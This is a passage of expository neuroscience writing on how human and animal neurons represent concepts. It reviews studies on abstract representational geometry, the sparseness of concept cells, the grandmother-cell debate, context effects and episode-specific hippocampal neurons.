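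Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that much of the dispute over whether brain activity is high- or low-dimensional comes from using one word for several quantities. The ambient dimensionality is the number of neurons recorded. The embedding dimensionality is the number of straight directions needed to contain the activity. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface the activity occupies. A sheet of paper has two intrinsic dimensions, even when it is folded into a crane that takes up three. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that help to track position. In rats exploring a flat area, the firing of more than a hundred of these cells stayed mostly within about six dimensions, and within those six it lay on a doughnut-shaped surface with two intrinsic dimensions.

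Embedding dimensionality affects what a linear readout can extract, while intrinsic dimensionality affects how many variables an observer may need to look for. A large embedding dimensionality, such as Posani and colleagues found across the mouse cortex, is therefore compatible with a simple description but doesn't guarantee one.

### Patients who worked out the rule

The strongest evidence that an abstract format accompanies understanding comes from people. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) gave epilepsy patients a task much like the monkeys'. The details here come from Courellis's doctoral thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025).

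On each trial, a patient saw one of four pictures, pressed a left or right button, and learned whether the answer was correct. A correct answer earned 25 cents or 5 cents, depending on the picture and the context. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct button switched for every picture, with no signal. A patient who knew that the rules came in two opposite sets could get all the remaining pictures right after one mistake, while a patient who had only learned which button went with which picture had to relearn each one.

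Seventeen patients completed 42 sessions. The group excluded six sessions in which the patient did no better than chance even on ordinary trials. It sorted the other 36 by whether the patient beat chance on the first new picture after the mistake that revealed a switch. Patients in both kinds of session had learned the task, but they inferred the hidden context in only one kind.

The sessions yielded 2,694 neurons in six areas, including 494 in the hippocampus. About a quarter of the neurons responded only to combinations of variables, such as a certain button in a certain context. A decoder applied to the hippocampal neurons could tell the two contexts apart across the eight conditions only in sessions with inference, where it also worked on conditions left out of its training. The same neurons also represented, in an abstract format, the distinction between the two pairs of pictures that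 shared a button. No other area represented both distinctions this way at the same time. The anterior cingulate cortex carried a context signal associated with inference, but only before the picture appeared.

These sessions provide a fairly good answer to Walters's question about time. Every session was divided into blocks, so drift should also have separated the contexts in the sessions without inference.

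When Courellis and colleagues looked at two pictures at a time, a decoder could often identify the context even in sessions without inference. It was right 63% of the time on average, against 67% in sessions with inference, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But without inference, the context shifted the response to each picture in a different direction, so a readout trained on one picture didn't work for another. With inference, the shifts were aligned. A neuron that distinguished the pictures might also fire more in one context for some pictures and less for others. On a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 4 (the same direction of change for all four pictures), these neurons averaged 1.8 without inference and 2.9 with it. Much of the change was therefore from something like the tetrahedron to something like the square.

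The proportion of neurons that individually tracked context also rose, but the abstract format remained when the group removed these neurons from the analysis, so someone studying cells one at a time would have missed most of it. In the ventral temporal cortex, which processes what things look like, 73% of neurons distinguished the pictures, and their code for the pictures hardly changed with inference.

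In the sessions with inference, the context direction was missing on trials that patients got wrong, even in the second before the picture appeared. The result also held when the group compared sessions in which patients did equally well on ordinary trials.

After the first session, the experimenters explained the hidden structure to every patient during a break that averaged four minutes, then started a second session with new pictures. Twelve patients did well enough on ordinary trials in both sessions to be compared. Five of them inferred the context only after the explanation. In their hippocampus, context was undetectable in the first session but was represented in an abstract format in the second, and the share of neurons that followed context rose from 8% to 18%. Four other patients acknowledged the explanation but still did not infer the context, and their neurons showed no sign of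 context in either session. The remaining three had worked out the structure for themselves. Their neurons already had parallel directions for context in the first session, although the stricter cross-condition test did not reach significance with so few patients.

The four patients who never inferred are the most informative, because they show that hearing the rule is not enough to produce the format, though not what is. Nobody assigned patients to infer or not, and those who inferred may have been more alert or more interested. The groups are also tiny. With 494 neurons over 36 sessions, or about 14 per session, the experimenters had to combine neurons from different patients as if they belonged to one brain. They did find that the context direction generalised between separate sets of sessions with inference, once they had aligned the two sets on some of the conditions, but they found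 no such agreement among sessions without inference.

Something similar seems to happen as monkeys learn. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that prefrontal neurons at first encoded all the available variables, but their activity occupied fewer dimensions once the monkeys had found the combination that predicted reward. That combination was an exclusive-or, a nonlinear mixture of variables. After learning, it had its own direction in the population's activity, and a readout for it transferred better than before.

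### One map for several players

A brain that generalised by using exactly the same code for its own position and someone else's would confuse the two. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues studied how the hippocampus avoids this in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026). Twenty-one patients used a joystick to chase one or two fleeing squares around a screen, and for five of them a predator sometimes chased the patient's marker.

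Of 726 hippocampal neurons, 29.5% followed the position of the patient's marker, 26.3% followed the prey the patient ended up catching, and 19% followed the prey left alone. Among the 176 neurons recorded in the version with a predator, 33% followed the predator. Many neurons followed more than one of these, and they did not form separate pools for self and others. A neuron's map for one player was nearly unrelated to its map for another. Across the population, the ten directions that captured 71% of the variation in the maps for the self captured about 12% of the variation for the chosen prey and 13% for the predator. A downstream region could therefore distinguish the players by reading different directions in the same neurons' activity.

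The maps were not independent, though. Chericoni and colleagues trained a decoder to tell whether the patient's own marker was on the left or right of the screen, and it also worked for the chosen prey, with 73% accuracy. For the unchosen prey it scored 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means that left and right were reversed. They count this as generalisation because the relation is systematic. It does not meet the definition of an abstract format used here, because the variable has not kept its direction, and an observer who trusted the decoder would get the unchosen prey's side wrong about two times in three.

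They did not have enough data to test whether the decoder transferred to the predator. They showed only that a linear transformation of the maps for the self could predict 28% of the variation in the predator maps in held-out data. They note that such a transformation doesn't guarantee that a readout will carry over. The players' positions are also correlated, because a patient chasing a square tends to be on the same side of the screen as the square, and looking at it. The group's model of each neuron allows for correlated positions, but the overlap may still affect the transfer scores.

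### Where the order might come from

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) propose that an abstract format arises when a learner has to use the same information for many tasks. They scrambled five hidden variables, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry, into an input of nearly 200 dimensions in which only about 4% of the units were active at a time. They then trained an artificial network to answer several yes-or-no questions about the variables, each based on a random weighted sum of all five, and examined the layer just before the answers.

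When trained on one question, the network kept little more than the answer, and its activity collapsed onto a line. The order appeared as the number of questions passed the number of variables. With eight questions, a readout trained to answer a new question on half of the possible inputs was more than 90% accurate on the other half. This happens because the answers to many such questions depend on the same five variables, so the most efficient way to produce them is to strengthen a five-dimensional component that serves every question.

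To test the limits, Johnston and Fusi divided the input space into a grid and gave each cell an arbitrary answer. Networks trained only on these arbitrary questions did not recover the variables, because the answer to one question barely helped with the next. When the training mixed 15 orderly questions with more than 45 arbitrary ones, the representation stayed strongly abstract, with a smaller nonlinear component that handled the exceptions. This combination is the bent square described earlier, and the result suggests why brains might have one.

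Bernardi and colleagues had found much the same in a network that learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was greater than 4. A decoder could recover all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four, but only the two splits the network had learned to report were abstract. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies both measures to language models, along with the comparison between sessions with and without inference.

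The theory doesn't explain how the patients acquired the format. The network needed long training on many questions, with an error signal that adjusted every connection, while five patients needed only a few minutes of explanation and one session of a single task. They may have drawn on variables their brains had already put in order, such as "the rule has flipped", but nobody has shown this.

It is also unclear why the resulting directions should match words that people use. Johnston and Fusi's network recovered the five variables because every orderly question was about them, and a mixture of colour and shape was as good a direction for the network as colour alone. Some machine learning methods try to give each variable its own unit, but Johnston and Fusi's measures can give the same perfect score to a population with one neuron per variable and to one in which every neuron mixes all the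 variables. An observer who has labelled a variable in a few situations can then identify it in new ones, but still can't tell from any one neuron what the brain is representing.

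## Does a concept cell stand for only one thing?

An observer who studies a concept cell alone can give it a name, but that name is based on the cell's responses to about a hundred pictures, and an adult can recognise tens of thousands of things. "Halle Berry" is a complete label only if the cell would not have responded to anything the experimenters left out.

### What a hundred pictures can show

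Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and a certain cell responds to 50 of them, or 0.5%. An experimenter shows the patient 100 of the 10,000, picked at random. The probability that the cell responds to none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The probability that it responds to exactly one is 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹, or about 30%, which leaves about 9% for two or more. Of the cells like this that respond at all, about 77% therefore respond to exactly one picture. Each of these seems to stand for a single thing, although it would also respond to 49 others.

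A cell with only one preferred thing would look the same, but experimenters would seldom find it, because 100 random pictures have only a 1% chance of including that thing. In the 2005 experiment, about 13% of units responded to at least one picture. This high rate is evidence against the idea that each cell stands for only one thing, but it doesn't rule the idea out, because the experimenters had chosen the pictures to suit the patients.

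Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated sparseness from the responses of 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. For each session, they calculated how likely the observed number of pictures that drew a response would be at every possible level of sparseness, then used Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a probability for each level. The average estimate was 0.54% when a response had to exceed the baseline by five standard deviations, and 1.2% when the threshold was three.

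At 0.54%, a typical picture activates about five million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them.

These figures could be too high or too low. An electrode with four wires has 120 to 140 hippocampal neurons within range, but researchers typically identify one to five, because most of the others stay silent. Missing these silent neurons makes the estimate too high, and so does using familiar pictures, which probably draw more responses than unfamiliar ones would. But some unresponsive neurons may have nothing to do with recognising things, and leaving out half of them raises the estimate to 0.9%. Waydo and colleagues think this last bias is small and treat their estimate as an upper bound.

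### Busy cells and quiet cells

The calculation assumes that all neurons are equally sparse, but the group's own averages suggest they aren't. In a typical session of 42 units and 88 pictures, a sparseness of 0.54% predicts about 16 responsive units. The experimenters found about eight, which between them responded to 16 pictures, so the responses were concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts.

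In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) fitted a model with two groups of neurons to a later, more detailed set of recordings. A model with a single level of sparseness fitted these data very badly. In the best fit for the hippocampus, 7% of neurons responded to 2.6% of things and the other 93% responded to 0.1%. The table shows how each kind of cell would respond to 100 random pictures.

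| Sparseness | Preferred things out of 10,000 | No response | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the example above) | 50 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 2.6% (busy cells) | 260 | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| 0.1% (quiet cells) | 10 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |

On these figures, the busy 7% produce about two-thirds of all responses, so the responses an experimenter sees don't represent the typical neuron well. But a cell that responds to exactly one picture in 100 has about an 86% chance of being one of the quiet ones, in which case it would have around ten preferred things rather than 50. A label naming just one thing would then describe the cell considerably better, though still incompletely. The model fitted the hippocampus well but the parahippocampal cortex poorly, and real neurons presumably vary more smoothly than a model with two groups allows.

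Magyar and Collins think a direct test is impossible because it would mean recording one cell's responses to an enormous number of things. At the pace of an ordinary screening session, 10,000 pictures would take 50 hours.

The way researchers define concept cells also hides some of the extra responses. In the story experiment, Niediek and colleagues found 339 units that responded to at least one picture. They removed the 25 that responded to more than one and looked for concept cells among the rest. This was sensible, since they needed cells tied to one item in the story, but it means that every concept cell in the experiment responded to only one picture by definition.

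### One object in four

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) reported a much higher estimate in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*. They suspected that showing the same pictures repeatedly makes neurons more selective, so they had patients discriminate objects in a single, more natural viewing session. Across 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, the average fraction of objects encoded was 26%, nearly 50 times the 0.54% estimate. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one, compared with 30% and 19% in the amygdala. The objects that a neuron encoded often came from different categories.

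If neurons generally responded to a quarter of all objects, almost every unit in a screening session would respond to at least one of 100 pictures. Most respond to none, so something about the methods must account for much of the difference between these results.

Researchers pick the cells with the most striking responses for further tests and publish them as examples, which certainly distorts the impression readers get. This screening can't explain the low estimate of sparseness, because that estimate included the unresponsive units. Choosing familiar pictures should have raised the estimate.

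Repetition probably contributes. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* reports recordings from 4,917 neurons in 25 patients. Repeated viewing sharpened the tuning of neurons in the amygdala and reduced overall firing in the hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex. Either change could push a weak response below the threshold. But repetition doesn't create the strong responses, since concept cells fire to their preferred item the first time it appears in an experiment, according to Arruda and Quian Quiroga.

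The response criterion matters too. Lowering the threshold from five standard deviations to three more than doubled the estimate of sparseness, partly by letting in random fluctuations. Some researchers use no threshold at all and define sparseness as

(average firing rate)² / average of the squared firing rates

A cell that fires 20 spikes to one picture and one spike to each of 99 others has a sparseness of 1% if only large responses count, but 28% by this formula. Magyar and Collins warn that the formula may mostly measure variation among weak responses. Valdez and colleagues counted objects, so their 26% didn't come from the formula, but a lenient criterion for counting an object would have a similar effect. Applying both criteria to the same neurons, during first and later viewings, would show how much each contributes.

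The film recordings from Bonn offer a partial check, since nobody chose the film to suit the neurons. Only 46 of the 2,286 neurons, or 2%, responded when the heroine, Summer, appeared, which is much closer to the low estimates than to 26%. Even when the researchers set the best possible threshold on each neuron's spike count, most of these neurons were nearly useless for telling whether Summer was on screen. A decoder that used the whole population scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a hard test for a concept cell, which may fire when a person appears and then stop while she is still in the shot. Summer was also a fictional character whom some patients may never have seen before.

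### All or none, or by degrees

If a cell responds to several people, an observer might still tell the people apart by how strongly it fires. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) tested this with pictures, written names and spoken names, as in the 2009 experiment, but presented each one 30 times instead of the usual six. Of 450 units in six patients, 35 responded to at least one person, and seven of those responded to more than one. One hippocampal neuron fired for three television celebrities.

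The responses were nearly all-or-none. A decoder could distinguish people who made the cell fire from people who didn't in 33 of the 35 units, but it could identify which picture the patient was seeing in only seven. When two pictures of the same person both made a cell respond, the strength of the response differed detectably in 20% of pairs. The group compared this with pairs of pictures of different people or things from an earlier experiment, *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018), where the figure was 14%, not a significant difference. So when one cell fires for both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, the number of spikes usually won't show which of them the patient is seeing. Timing helps a little, because the delay before firing differed in 19% of pairs showing different people or things and 9% of pairs showing the same one.

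A real difference could go undetected even with 30 showings. The experiment also compared only a few people, who were quite dissimilar. A response that falls off steeply can look all-or-none if every picture lies either at the top of the slope or far beyond the bottom.

*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Karkowski, Kehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that concept cells have semantic tuning curves, with firing that declines as pictures become less related to the preferred one. The curves varied in width and were steepest in the hippocampus. To measure them, the researchers used software that analysed spikes while the patient was still looking at pictures. When a picture made a neuron respond, the software chose new pictures that were close to it in meaning, because these were the most likely to produce further responses. Across the population, models that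 treat meaning as a position in a continuous space predicted activity better than models built on categories or on networks of links.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that each cell stands for only one thing, because it tests the pictures that random sampling almost always misses. It also comes from the laboratory of Mormann, who advocates concept cells. It does not quite settle whether the responses to individual things are graded, because different patterns of response can produce the same averages. Imagine 12 things at three distances from Ana, four at each distance. One cell fires 20 spikes for all four of the nearest things, two of the middle four and one of the furthest four, and none for the rest. Its averages at the three distances are 20, 10 and 5. A second cell has the same averages, but it fires 20, 10 or 5 spikes for every thing at the corresponding distance.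 The first cell responds either fully or not at all to each thing, while the second responds more strongly the closer a thing is to Ana. Telling them apart requires looking at the response to each thing separately.

Either cell would explain a result that cells responding to only one thing can't. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units while patients viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. Decoders trained to recognise a category from some of its pictures also recognised it in pictures left out of the training. If one cell fired only for dogs and another only for cats, learning how the first responds would not help a decoder interpret the second. Some neurons must therefore respond to several members of a category, although they need not be the ones researchers call concept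 cells.

### What the neighbours have in common

Things may share a cell because they are close in meaning, linked in the patient's experience or similar in appearance. All three could be true of Aniston and Kudrow, so other pairs are more informative. *A theory of the brain* (2012) mentions one neuron that fired to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and another that fired to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. A spider looks nothing like a snake, so appearance is a poor explanation for the second neuron. Similarity of meaning is also a poor explanation for the neuron that fired to aeroplanes and Leslie Nielsen, and a link through one film is much more plausible.

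For some cells, Cao and colleagues favour the visual account, in which a neuron responds to a region of feature space. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* extends this account to objects and uses it to explain why medial temporal neurons respond so sparsely.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the face experiment showed each picture only once and counted anything two standard deviations above the baseline as a response, so many responses may be false alarms. They also find the supposed regions of feature space convoluted, and point out that the cells took 438 milliseconds to respond to single identities, which is slow for visual processing. The worry about false alarms is reasonable, but the regions also predicted how the neurons responded to new faces, which would not happen if the responses were random errors. It is harder to answer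 the objection that people with similar faces may also be related in meaning. Starting from the picture that a cell responds to most strongly, testing pictures that look similar but differ in meaning, and then pictures that are similar in meaning but look different, would help to show whether the cell responds to appearance or meaning.

### The argument over grandmother cells

Whether these are grandmother cells depends partly on the definition. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers revived the idea in 2009. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes his definition, in which a grandmother cell is a unit that codes for one familiar thing, does not directly help represent anything else, and has an output that an observer can interpret on its own. Asim Roy, who wrote that article, also counts categories as concepts. For Roy, a neuron that responds to animals or to houses is therefore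 also evidence for grandmother cells.

Quian Quiroga does not call the neurons he helped to discover "grandmother cells". Waydo (2008) gives the group's reason in *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes*. The cells seem to fit the description, but nobody has tested enough pictures or recorded enough neurons to claim this. David Plaut and James McClelland, who model cognition with distributed networks, replied to Bowers in 2010 that he had taken too narrow a view of distributed codes, which can include highly selective units. Barwich adds that showing that grandmother cells are possible is a weak argument that they exist.

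Bowers has a possible explanation for the extra responses. A cell might fire to Kudrow because she reminds the patient of Aniston, in which case it contributes nothing to representing Kudrow. But being reminded takes time, and for most pairs of different identities Rey and colleagues could detect no difference in delay, so this explanation is hard to apply to every case. Roy's broader definition avoids the problem, but if it includes cells for towers and for frightening animals, almost any set of related things can become a concept once someone has found a phrase for it. That makes the broad definition too easy to satisfy to be worth defending, while the sampling estimates and the semantic tuning curves both count against the strict one.

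### Reading with an imprecise label

A neuron's label can be very useful even if the neuron also responds to related things. In an experiment Roy describes, Moran Cerf and colleagues found four neurons in each patient, each responding to a different picture. The patient then saw two of the pictures superimposed and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer adjusted the mixture according to which neurons were firing more. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials (69%), failed in 202 and ran out of time in 66. The computer only had to choose between two known pictures, so it made no difference whether the Aniston neuron would also have fired for Kudrow.

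Without such a list, the label is much less reliable. If a cell responds to ten things that are equally likely to come to mind, a label naming one of them is right one time in ten, even if it was right every time during screening. A wider label, such as "actresses from that series", will be right more often but is less specific. Unlike a single name, it also lets the observer predict the cell's response to things nobody has tested.

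Several cells together can recover the precision that one cell lacks. Suppose two cells each respond to 50 things out of 10,000. If the two sets are unrelated, they will share on average only 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 things by chance, so when both cells fire, the patient is very probably thinking of something they share. Cells that respond to related things overlap far more, so they narrow the choice less. The observer also has to know both sets and read the cells in combination instead of one at a time. If a patient's own experience links the things a cell responds to, as it may have linked aeroplanes and Leslie Nielsen, a dictionary of what each cell responds to in that patient will be wrong for the next.

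## Does context change what a concept cell signals?

A label for a concept cell also has to stay accurate across situations. If a cell fires for Ana in a café but not at an airport, the label "Ana" will often be wrong, and only a longer label, "Ana in a café", would be right. Firing for a specific combination but not for its parts is called conjunctive coding. Experimenters regularly find it in the hippocampus of rats and monkeys, but they disagree about how common it is in people.

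### Two stories about one person

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with nine patients. For each session they chose two people, at least one of whom had made a neuron respond during screening, and wrote two short stories about each. Five of the 21 sessions used places instead. Each story had four pictures, showing its time, place, person and event. In one, the patient runs into the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and Chan admires the patient's colourful shirt. After going through all four stories, the patient saw the picture of each story's time and had 12 seconds to retell the rest of that story aloud. This cycle ran 10 to 15 times.

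Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. Only one of the 33 also changed its response with the story. That one may be a false positive, because at a 1% threshold, 33 units would produce at least one false positive about 28% of the time even if the story affected none of them.

Both stories about each person used the same photograph, so the steady response might have reflected the photograph rather than the person. The retelling is a better test because the patient spoke without seeing the photograph. The group could analyse 22 of the 33 units during retelling. Sixteen still distinguished the two people, and none distinguished the stories.

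A decoder that used every neuron in a session identified the person 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50% for each. The story score is less informative than it looks, because the "first" story about one person had nothing in common with the "first" story about the other, so the neurons had no reason to respond differently to "first" and "second" stories. In a fairer test, a decoder had to pick the exact story out of four and was right 39% of the time. Identifying the person 84% of the time and then guessing between that person's two stories would give 42%, so the neurons seem to have provided no information about which of the two stories it was.

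### How much a null result can exclude

Failing to find a difference does not show that there isn't one, so Rey and colleagues added an equivalence test. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest difference that will count as negligible, and then runs two tests, one to rule out that the response to the first story exceeds the response to the second by the margin or more, and one to rule out the reverse. If both succeed, the true difference probably lies within the margin. At least 95% of the comparisons that had shown no significant difference passed.

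The margin matters a great deal here, because the group did not base it on how large a difference would matter to the brain. They calculated it from the number of trials:

d₀ = √[2(z₁ + z₂)² / n]

Here n is the number of trials per story, z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the experimenter accepts, and d₀ is in standard deviations of the neuron's response from trial to trial. Experimenters commonly accept a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and a 20% risk of missing it, which makes z₁ 1.645 and z₂ 1.282. With 15 trials per story, d₀ is then about 1.07. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes on average in one story, with a standard deviation of 3. Passing the test would show only that its average in the other story is probably between about 7 and 13. That result would rule out a cell that fires for Ana in the café but not at the airport. It would not rule out one that fires 20% more in the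 café.

The sample is also small. One unit in 33 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 16%.

None of the other 704 units responded differently to the two stories. A 1% threshold should have produced about seven false positives, so the procedure was probably stricter than that. The group also counted a response only if the firing had a clear onset, which could exclude weak or slow effects. They counted spikes for about half a second after the picture of the person appeared, so they would have missed a neuron that signalled the waterfalls only while the waterfalls were on the screen.

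### Five questions about the same pictures

A larger experiment from Bonn found that context had more influence. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each session had 300 trials, and each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?", which served as the context. The patient then saw two of four pictures in turn and chose the one that answered the question.

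While the pictures were on the screen, 597 neurons fired differently depending on the picture, 200 fired differently depending on the question, and 50 showed an interaction, meaning that the effect of the picture depended on the question. Chance would produce about three of each kind. One neuron responded to a biscuit whatever the question. Another responded to every picture, but only when the question had been "Older?". A third responded to a train only when the patient had to judge which picture was brighter.

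Most picture neurons (524 of 597) showed no general effect of the question. The exceptions were concentrated in the hippocampus, where the responses of 37 of 174 picture neurons (21%) also varied with the question and 18 (10%) showed an interaction between picture and question. If the units that Rey and colleagues recorded had been as sensitive to context as these neurons in the same brain regions, the probability of finding at most one context-sensitive unit would have been only about 2.5%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the studies.

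The Bonn experiment was better at detecting small changes, because patients saw each picture about 30 times under each question. The contexts also differed in kind, because a question determines what the patient has to do with the picture, while putting Jackie Chan in a story about a waterfall doesn't change who he is. Bausch and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that experiments should now vary contexts that don't affect how people process the picture.

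An interaction is only sometimes a problem for an observer. Suppose one neuron fires 12 spikes to a hamburger under four of the questions, 18 under the fifth, and 2 to everything else. Another fires 12 spikes to a train under one question and 2 in every other case. Both show an interaction, but "hamburger" is still the right label for the first, while an observer who labeled the second "train" would wrongly expect a response to trains under the other four questions. The 10% includes both kinds of neuron, so it is an upper limit on how many of these neurons are strictly conjunctive. Across all 3,109 neurons, the interaction accounted for barely more variation than it did in shuffled data (0.036 against 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the picture accounted for 0.114.

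When the group pooled neurons from many sessions, a decoder identified the picture almost perfectly, even under questions it had not been trained on. It identified the question 76% of the time from pictures it had not been trained on, against 20% for guessing, so both variables were in something close to an abstract format. With neurons from only one session, accuracy for the question fell to between 23% and 30%, so an observer of a single patient could usually tell which picture the patient was looking at but would learn little about which question was being asked.

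If separate cells represent the picture and the question, something has to connect them. The group found that when a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired, a question neuron in the hippocampus on the same side tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment but persisted afterward, as if the task had strengthened a connection. The finding is based on 40 pairs of neurons from four patients, and the effect was significant in only two of the patients when each was analyzed individually.

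### Cells that fire for something not on the screen

In the earlier experiment by Bausch and colleagues, 33 of 61 concept neurons fired during comparisons with their own concept, even when it was no longer on the screen. One neuron's preferred picture was a tie. When the patient had to compare the tie with a strawberry shown after it, the neuron fired at the strawberry as well. Across the neurons, this second response came about 400 milliseconds later than the response to the preferred picture.

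Two control tasks kept the same sequence of pictures, but patients no longer compared them with each other. In one, patients counted coloured crosses, and the neuron did not fire at the strawberry. In the other, they compared each picture with a third thing named in the question, and the neuron fired at the strawberry only when that thing was the tie. The late firing was also absent when patients compared only the brightness of the two pictures, which they could do without thinking about ties.

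The label "tie" is correct if it refers to what the patient is thinking about, although it would count as an error if checked against the strawberry on the screen. Silence is harder to interpret. These neurons stopped firing when the patient's attention moved elsewhere, then resumed half a second after a prompt made the tie relevant again. The patient had evidently kept the tie in memory while the neurons were silent.

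A label might still fail if the patient starts doing something completely different. In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) recorded 1,173 neurons while five patients did two unrelated tasks in succession. In the first, they watched for immediate repeats in a series of faces or objects. In the second, they steered around a virtual beach, opened treasure chests and tried to remember where each item had been.

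Some neurons kept the same role. Of the 102 that responded to faces in the first task, 31 also responded when an item appeared in a chest, compared with about 18 expected by chance. Others seemed to switch roles. Of the 69 that responded to objects in the first task, 17 fired on the beach according to whether the patient was heading for the first, second, third or fourth chest, compared with about nine expected by chance. In the version with faces, 18 neurons did this, which is close to the 16 or so expected by chance.

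This is weak evidence against labels for concept cells, because the neurons that seemed to switch had responded to pictures in general rather than to one person or object. Donoghue and colleagues do not call the switching mixed selectivity, since each neuron could still be selective within a task. But a label that an observer learned for such a neuron in one task would still be wrong in the next.

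### Neurons for a single episode

The strongest challenge comes from neurons that seem to stand for a whole event. In the indexing theory of memory, a hippocampal neuron has no preference until the brain assigns it to an event as the event happens. When the neuron fires later, it helps reactivate all the parts of the event in the cortex. Such a neuron is a pointer, like a concept cell, but it points to one evening in the café with Ana rather than to Ana.

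*Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (Kolibius, Roux and colleagues, 2023) looked for these neurons in 16 patients. The patients saw an animal with two other pictures, of famous faces or places, and made up a vivid story connecting them. Later they saw the animal again and tried to recall the other two pictures. The researchers called a neuron episode-specific if it fired unusually strongly both when the patient invented a particular story and when the patient recalled it. Of 585 hippocampal neurons, 136 (23%) qualified, significantly more than in shuffled data. Each neuron could qualify through any story the patient remembered, so the 23% is not an estimate of how common such cells are.

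Every picture belonged to only one story, so a concept cell for one of the pictures could have produced the same result. To address this, the group excluded neurons that fired as soon as the animal appeared. In a second experiment, with 14 patients and 216 neurons, they also showed every picture six times afterwards, outside any story, and did not count episodes that contained a picture the neuron responded to. Thirty-eight neurons still qualified. When the group loosened the criterion so far that 155 of the 216 neurons counted as possible concept cells, 36 still qualified.

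That rules out concept cells for the pictures, but not for whatever else was in the stories. A patient who had to connect a zebra with a film star might well have added a beach or a sister. A concept cell for the sister would fire both when the patient invented the story and when the patient recalled it, even though the researchers had never shown her picture. Rey and colleagues wrote the stories themselves, so this explanation is less of a worry in their experiment. They object instead that each episode in the other experiment occurred only once, so nobody knows whether the firing would be reliable. Kolibius and colleagues answer that people remember events that happen only once, and that repeated recall might change the neurons involved.

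The link to successful memory is also uncertain. The group found no significant number of these neurons for forgotten stories, but patients forgot fewer stories than they remembered. After a correction for this imbalance, the difference between remembered and forgotten stories disappeared.

Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, analysed another laboratory's recordings without having to label any neuron. The patients had tried to tell pictures they had seen earlier from new ones. If a few neurons fire strongly to a few remembered pictures, the spike counts for old pictures should include more extremely high values than those for new pictures. The hippocampus showed this difference, but it was not significant (p = 0.07), while the contrast with the amygdala was just significant (p = 0.049). The effect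 in the hippocampus was clearer for old pictures that patients correctly recognised (p = 0.036), and it came from the highest 0.25% of all responses. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* reports a similar signal for words, again only in the hippocampus.

Tallman and colleagues argue that this result rebuts the view that people store memories in overlapping groups of concept cells. But the pictures appeared one at a time, not in varying combinations, so the result doesn't show that any neuron responded to a combination. A concept cell that fires more when the patient recognises its picture would also lengthen the tail of the distribution.

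### The dispute over pattern separation

These experiments address a disagreement about how the hippocampus keeps similar memories apart. If two evenings with Ana activated mostly the same neurons, recalling one might bring back parts of the other. The proposed solution is pattern separation, in which the hippocampus gives similar events dissimilar patterns of activity. Quian Quiroga (2020) argues in *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus* that the human hippocampus does not do this. In his view, the neurons for Ana fire in the same way on both evenings, and the memories differ only in which other concept cells fire with them.

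One of his arguments is that there are too few neurons to give every combination its own assembly, a shortage that also limits mixed selectivity. Representing 1,000 people and 1,000 places separately takes only 2,000 assemblies, but representing every combination of a person and a place would take a million. Rolls (2021), in *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, replies that this is irrelevant to memory storage. When the neurons in a network excite one another, the number of memories the network can hold depends on how many connections each neuron receives from the others and how sparse the patterns are, not on the number of possible combinations.

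Rolls also argues that experimenters have tested the wrong cells with the wrong tasks. Pattern separation is thought to happen in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that sends its output to neighbouring CA3, and the methods used with patients can't show which part a wire has reached. Most studies of concept cells did not test memory for events, and in one that taught patients to link people with places, learning often took about six trials. Rolls does not accept a neuron's responses to several related people as evidence against pattern separation, because neurons throughout the cortex respond in this graded way.

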